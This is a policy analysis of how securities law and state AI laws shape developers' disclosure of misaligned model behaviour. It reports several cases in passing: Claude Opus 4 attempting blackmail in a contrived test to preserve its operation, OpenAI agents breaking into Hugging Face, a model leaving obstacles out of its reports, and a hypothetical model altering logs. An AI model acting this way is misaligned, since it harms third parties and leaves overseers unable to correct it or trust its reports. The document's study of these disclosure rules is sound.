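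In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that one Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the technology, and that a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. The website The State of AI argued that frank wording in Anthropic's prospectus would give plaintiffs and hostile politicians a damaging admission, while milder wording would contradict a serving head of alignment research. Under the Omnicare ruling, one employee's dissent does not make a company's opinion misleading, but a senior specialist's dissent matters more than a junior lawyer's.

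Forecasts made in an initial public offering have less legal protection than later ones. Since 1995 a safe harbour has shielded listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts included meaningful warnings or the plaintiff can't prove the company knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. Under an older doctrine, courts can still excuse a forecast in an offering if it comes with specific warnings, but that protection is less certain.

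Customers reward reassurance in a system card, but securities law gives a company reason to be cautious in a prospectus. There, "we expect the risk to remain low" is a forecast that could be used as evidence against the company, while "we cannot guarantee that our safeguards will work" is a warning that protects it. A warning can still mislead investors if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for leaving its warnings about privacy unchanged after it had found a flaw in the Google+ social network.

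### Anthropic's prospectus beside its system cards

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. The table compares some of the filing's wording on misalignment with what Anthropic had published elsewhere. The prospectus extracts come from CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

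| Subject | Prospectus | System cards and other safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | risk from misalignment graded "low" |
| Blackmail | models could use it to "preserve the model's continued operation or access" | Opus 4 attempted it in 84 per cent of runs of a contrived test |
| Outside systems | models could gain access; recent incidents cited as an example | three organisations, six runs out of 141,006 |
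| Decisions to release | judgement calls, with no guarantee that safeguards are adequate | detailed arguments for each risk grade |

The prospectus describes possible harms in graver terms than the safety documents, which are more exact about what has happened. These accounts are compatible, since a catastrophe can be possible but unlikely. But an investor who read only the quoted passages would learn that a model might blackmail someone, but not that one had often done so in a test. A reader of the system cards would see "low" used to describe a risk that Anthropic's lawyers thought serious enough to call existential. Anthropic did cite the real break-ins, rather than presenting them as merely hypothetical.

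thezvi thinks that the filing is too mild despite its length. After a close reading, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He also thought that Anthropic had understated its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. The criticism is fair as far as emphasis goes. Ninety-three pages of risks, many of which any company would list, can hide the few that matter most. It is harder to show that Anthropic misled anyone, because its statement that AI may threaten humanity's existence leaves little room for a graver one.

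The warnings did not seem to put investors off. Anthropic sold the shares above its expected range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. They later fell below the offer price, then recovered. The company's third-quarter revenue rose 47 per cent from the previous quarter, which probably mattered more to buyers than any warning. The listing shows that a developer can publish such warnings and still raise a record sum, but not that the warnings helped.

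Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to hurry. One special share gives its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure new models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

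Financial commitments may put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholders' votes. The company has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It would owe that money on schedule even if it shelved a model, and it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. thezvi also reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did the same, which seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary.

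Because Anthropic is a listed company, investors can also sue over any public statement outside its formal filings that misleads the market, including a system card, if they prove that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that this rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. As under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, a developer may therefore be safer leaving a finding out than playing it down, unless another rule requires it to publish the finding.

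## Laws and proposals that would reward candour

Under the laws described so far, a developer that discovers misaligned behaviour often does best to say little about it. Lawmakers can change that by making silence and understatement riskier, or by making frank reports less damaging to the developer. The 2026 reforms mostly try the first approach, and hardly any take the second.

### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

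On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as behaviour that might get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

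OpenAI's proposed definition depends much less than SB 53's on the developer's own view of the risk. SB 53 currently requires a developer to report that a model deceived it only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the proposal, the test would be whether the model could have broken into someone else's system and exposed confidential data, which the Hugging Face attack would clearly have met. A duty to monitor would also make it harder for a developer with bad news to pass for one that never looked.

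As Constantin describes it, the request would require developers to watch for incidents, which does little for the public unless they must also report them. The definition also leaves out cases where a model deceives its users or its developer without entering anyone else's system. It would not cover the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra's habit of leaving known obstacles out of its reports.

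OpenAI had already suffered bad publicity from a break-in, so a rule forcing its rivals to disclose theirs would have done it comparatively little harm. The company may still have been sincere. Its change of position was smaller than the headline suggests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), a Spanish-language report, OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom in August 2025 asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones but did not name SB 53.

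*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 31 August as the end of that year's session. OpenAI published its request ten days earlier, so an amendment would probably need a new bill in the next session.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois went further than California by requiring outside audits. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

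The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, its four kinds of critical safety incident and its ban on misleading statements, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In Illinois too, therefore, developers would probably not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But they must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

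From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance only with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer failed to report one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations.

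The audit is better suited to catching understatement. The invented developer published a sentence about "inaccurate logs" when its safety team's memo called the behaviour deliberate concealment. In California, the memo might come to light only through an employee or a lawsuit. An Illinois auditor would have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which should include the memo. If the auditor concluded that the sentence was materially misleading, they would have to describe this in the audit report as a deviation from the law. The company would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

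The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient. As in California, the ban on false claims does not cover how often a model lies to customers, so the audit would not test those claims. The law also leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a clean audit does not shield a company from lawsuits, and a frank report carries the same legal risk as before.

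### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first version, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that version with one focused on transparency and reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended New York law, SB 53 and the Illinois law as versions of one template.

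Like Illinois, New York sets a deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, the deadlines would have run from around 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. A report would have been due by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. A shorter deadline gives a company less time both to polish its interpretation and to learn what happened. OpenAI's first public account, written a day after the discovery, gave a misleading impression of how it had detected the attack. Illinois lets developers correct such errors by amending their first report.

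### California's auditors and the missing safe harbour

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a way of designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations".

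A safe harbour shields a company from some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. An earlier version of California's SB 813 contained something like one. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises that version and describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, omits the presumption. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, and does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

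The presumption would have rewarded developers for passing an audit, so losing it was only a limited loss for candour. A developer that published an alarming finding and failed to get certified would have gained nothing, while one that kept quiet and passed would have gained a defence. The signed law gives honest developers little, but it does give auditors a useful incentive to report accurately. The state must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when deciding whether to suspend an organisation's designation, so an auditor that helps a client play down a finding risks its own designation.

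Anthropic has proposed a more direct check on developers understating risk. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the company's June 2026 plan for mandatory outside evaluators. They would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review that includes whether they disagreed with the developer's overall assessment of each risk. Unlike an Illinois auditor, who checks whether the developer complied with the law, an outside evaluator would judge whether a rating such as "very low" was correct.

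In the same month, however, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the government should block models that fail safety standards. Such a rule might make the public safer, but a developer could then lose a whole product over a serious finding. Developers would have a stronger reason to describe such findings mildly, so independent evaluators would matter more.

### Voluntary pacts and a federal bill

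On 4 September the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification. They did not see the pact as a replacement for legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

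An outside auditor could make it harder for managers to keep bad findings from their directors, but readers of system cards would benefit only if the auditor's conclusions became public. The accord might also have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission has often treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord could face a complaint.

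Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in Congress in July that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Like SB 53, the bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), covers deception only when it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and involves materially increased catastrophic risk.

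| Reform | Status | Risk of staying silent | Risk of understating | Cost of being frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | proposal | higher for break-ins, if reporting is compulsory | unchanged | unchanged |
| Illinois SB 315 | in force January 2027, audits from 2028 | higher, with a 72-hour deadline | higher, through a yearly audit | unchanged |
| New York's RAISE Act | in force January 2027 | higher, with a 72-hour deadline | similar to California's | unchanged |
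| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | signed September 2026 | unchanged | slightly higher for firms that choose an audit | slightly lower if an audit helps in court |
| Anthropic's evaluators | proposal | slightly higher | much higher, through published dissent | unchanged, unless a grave finding blocks release |
| White House accord | signed, voluntary | unchanged in law | depends on what auditors publish | unchanged |

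### Protected reporting in aviation and hospitals

Other industries have tried to lower the cost of frankness itself. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the fine or licence suspension that it would otherwise impose, provided that:

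- the person filed the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

The FAA ran the programme at first, but soon handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could ground them. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 8,000 by the late 2010s. Heavier air traffic and easier electronic forms account for some of that growth.

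In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of punishment, and made it an offence not to report. The number of reports rose from about 15 in the year before to about 980 in the first year after. Because the protection and the duty to report were introduced together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise.

These systems protect individuals. A closer parallel for an AI developer is a separate FAA programme for airlines that disclose their own violations. An airline avoids a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it before the FAA finds out, stops it at once and puts a lasting fix in place. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on more than 40 aircraft, but it did not stop the violation at once. It kept flying the aircraft for days, and the FAA supervisor who should have enforced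 that condition acquiesced. Two FAA inspectors exposed this the following year, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

A 2005 federal law gives hospitals a different kind of protection, which covers analyses of their mistakes. If a hospital prepares an analysis for a certified patient safety organisation and sends it there, plaintiffs generally can't obtain it or use it in court. The law doesn't protect medical records or information that the hospital collects for other purposes, and it has a few exceptions, such as for some criminal cases. The hospital can therefore discuss its errors frankly, while the patient's lawyers can still get the facts of what happened.

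The evidence that this protection increased reporting is weaker. Government inspectors found that 59 per cent of general acute-care hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation by 2019, but this figure doesn't show how candidly they reported harm. A review of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, shortly before the detailed rules took effect, found that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought the event was one they should report, a problem that legal protection can't fix.

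Candour can also cost less than lawyers fear. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation in 2001. Lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits, though malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state.

### What carries over to a company that profits

A pilot gains nothing from a near miss, but an AI developer earns money from the model whose misbehaviour it reports. Generous legal protection for such reports could therefore reward a company for releasing a risky model and confessing afterwards. The protection would have to exclude violations that the company chose to risk, and someone would have to check that the company had fixed the fault.

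*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting harmful events involving AI. It would shield companies from punitive enforcement only if they reported promptly and transparently and were not guilty of wilful negligence or misconduct. Reporting would be compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for lesser ones. Companies would also get something in return, such as access to combined data from the whole industry. Since an actual event would trigger each report, a developer would have less discretion than when it writes a periodic summary of its own risks.

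The reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed mostly require companies to report, and give legal protection to individuals who report voluntarily. Drug manufacturers, for example, must report harmful reactions, while doctors who choose to report them are protected. The American system for reporting reactions to vaccines is an exception, because it also protects manufacturers. A state that followed the usual pattern would require AI developers to report and would protect employees and outside testers who contradict them. SB 53 does this only in part, because its protections leave out contractors.

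Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports can't show how large a risk is without the base rate, meaning how often people use the system. For example, Anthropic's six break-in runs mean little unless readers know that it searched 141,006 runs. Reporting also depends on companies and users recognising reportable events, as the hospital figures show.

A legal shield would change less than its supporters might hope. In the worked example at the start, a frank report cost 45, made up of 40 in lost business and 5 in the expected cost of plaintiffs using it as evidence. A shield would remove only the 5, leaving a cost of 40, compared with 12 for a mild report. Under the stricter rule, which raises the cost of a mild report to 50, silence would still cost only 30. In that case, the shield would make a frank report the option with the lowest cost only if the chance of exposure were between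 0.40 and 0.45.

The shield would matter more to a company that expects large lawsuits. If proof of its knowledge added 300 to its losses instead of 50, a frank report would cost 70 without the shield and 40 with it. But the money the company saved would otherwise have gone to the people its model had harmed. A state could instead shield developers only from its own fines and leave victims free to sue, but SB 53's fines are too small for that to change much.

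Copying the hospitals' privilege would let staff write candid memos about a model's conduct without giving plaintiffs evidence. But the memo calling the altered logs "deliberate concealment" is also the best proof that the public sentence about "inaccurate logs" was misleading. If that memo were privileged, the company would have better internal discussions but less reason to tell the public what they concluded. A narrower privilege could make an exception for cases about whether the company had misled the public. Confidential reports to a regulator, as in the EU, reduce the loss of business more than a privilege would, but the public still does not see the finding.

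### Why a state can demand a finding more easily than a verdict

Instead of relying on these incentives, lawmakers could order developers to publish a frank judgement of the risk, but in the United States the First Amendment makes that difficult. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* ruling, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply much stricter tests when a state forces a company to express an opinion, and few laws pass them.

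In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional. The provisions required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court reasoned that this made companies reveal their views on contested subjects, which goes beyond describing a product. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce the provisions.

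Three weeks earlier, the same court had decided a more relevant case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, about another California law. That law required online services to report on how their products might harm children and to plan ways to reduce the risk. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment too, partly because it forced companies to give opinions about potential harm. A rule that made OpenAI publish a "low", "medium" or "high" grade for loss of control would be open to a similar challenge.

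The court's treatment of two California climate laws suggests a similar distinction. In November 2025, while it considered an appeal, the court blocked a requirement that companies publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, but not a requirement that they publish their greenhouse gas emissions. That order was provisional, so it is only a hint about how the court will rule.

A developer could cite these cases against a rule that required it to explain why a finding matters. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which included a duty to explain results, came closer to such a rule than the signed law did. California could answer that describing the safety of one's own product is much more like ordinary commercial disclosure than defining hate speech is. Securities law also requires companies to discuss the risks they face, and courts have long accepted that. Reports that go only to officials,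 such as SB 53's incident reports, may be easier to defend than published ones.

A safer option for states is to prohibit misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect, though a court might not count every safety publication as commercial speech. Another is to rely on the judgment of outsiders. An Illinois auditor's report or an Anthropic-style evaluator's published dissent expresses the outsider's opinion, so the state does not force the developer to condemn its own model. The developer might still object to having to publish the report on its website.

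The simplest option is to require developers to publish the facts readers need to judge a test result, such as the number of runs, the instructions given to the model, the version tested and any outside tester's written objection. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to add the number of runs and the text of the emails to its account of the blackmail test. The rule would be much easier to defend in court than one requiring Anthropic to call the result serious.
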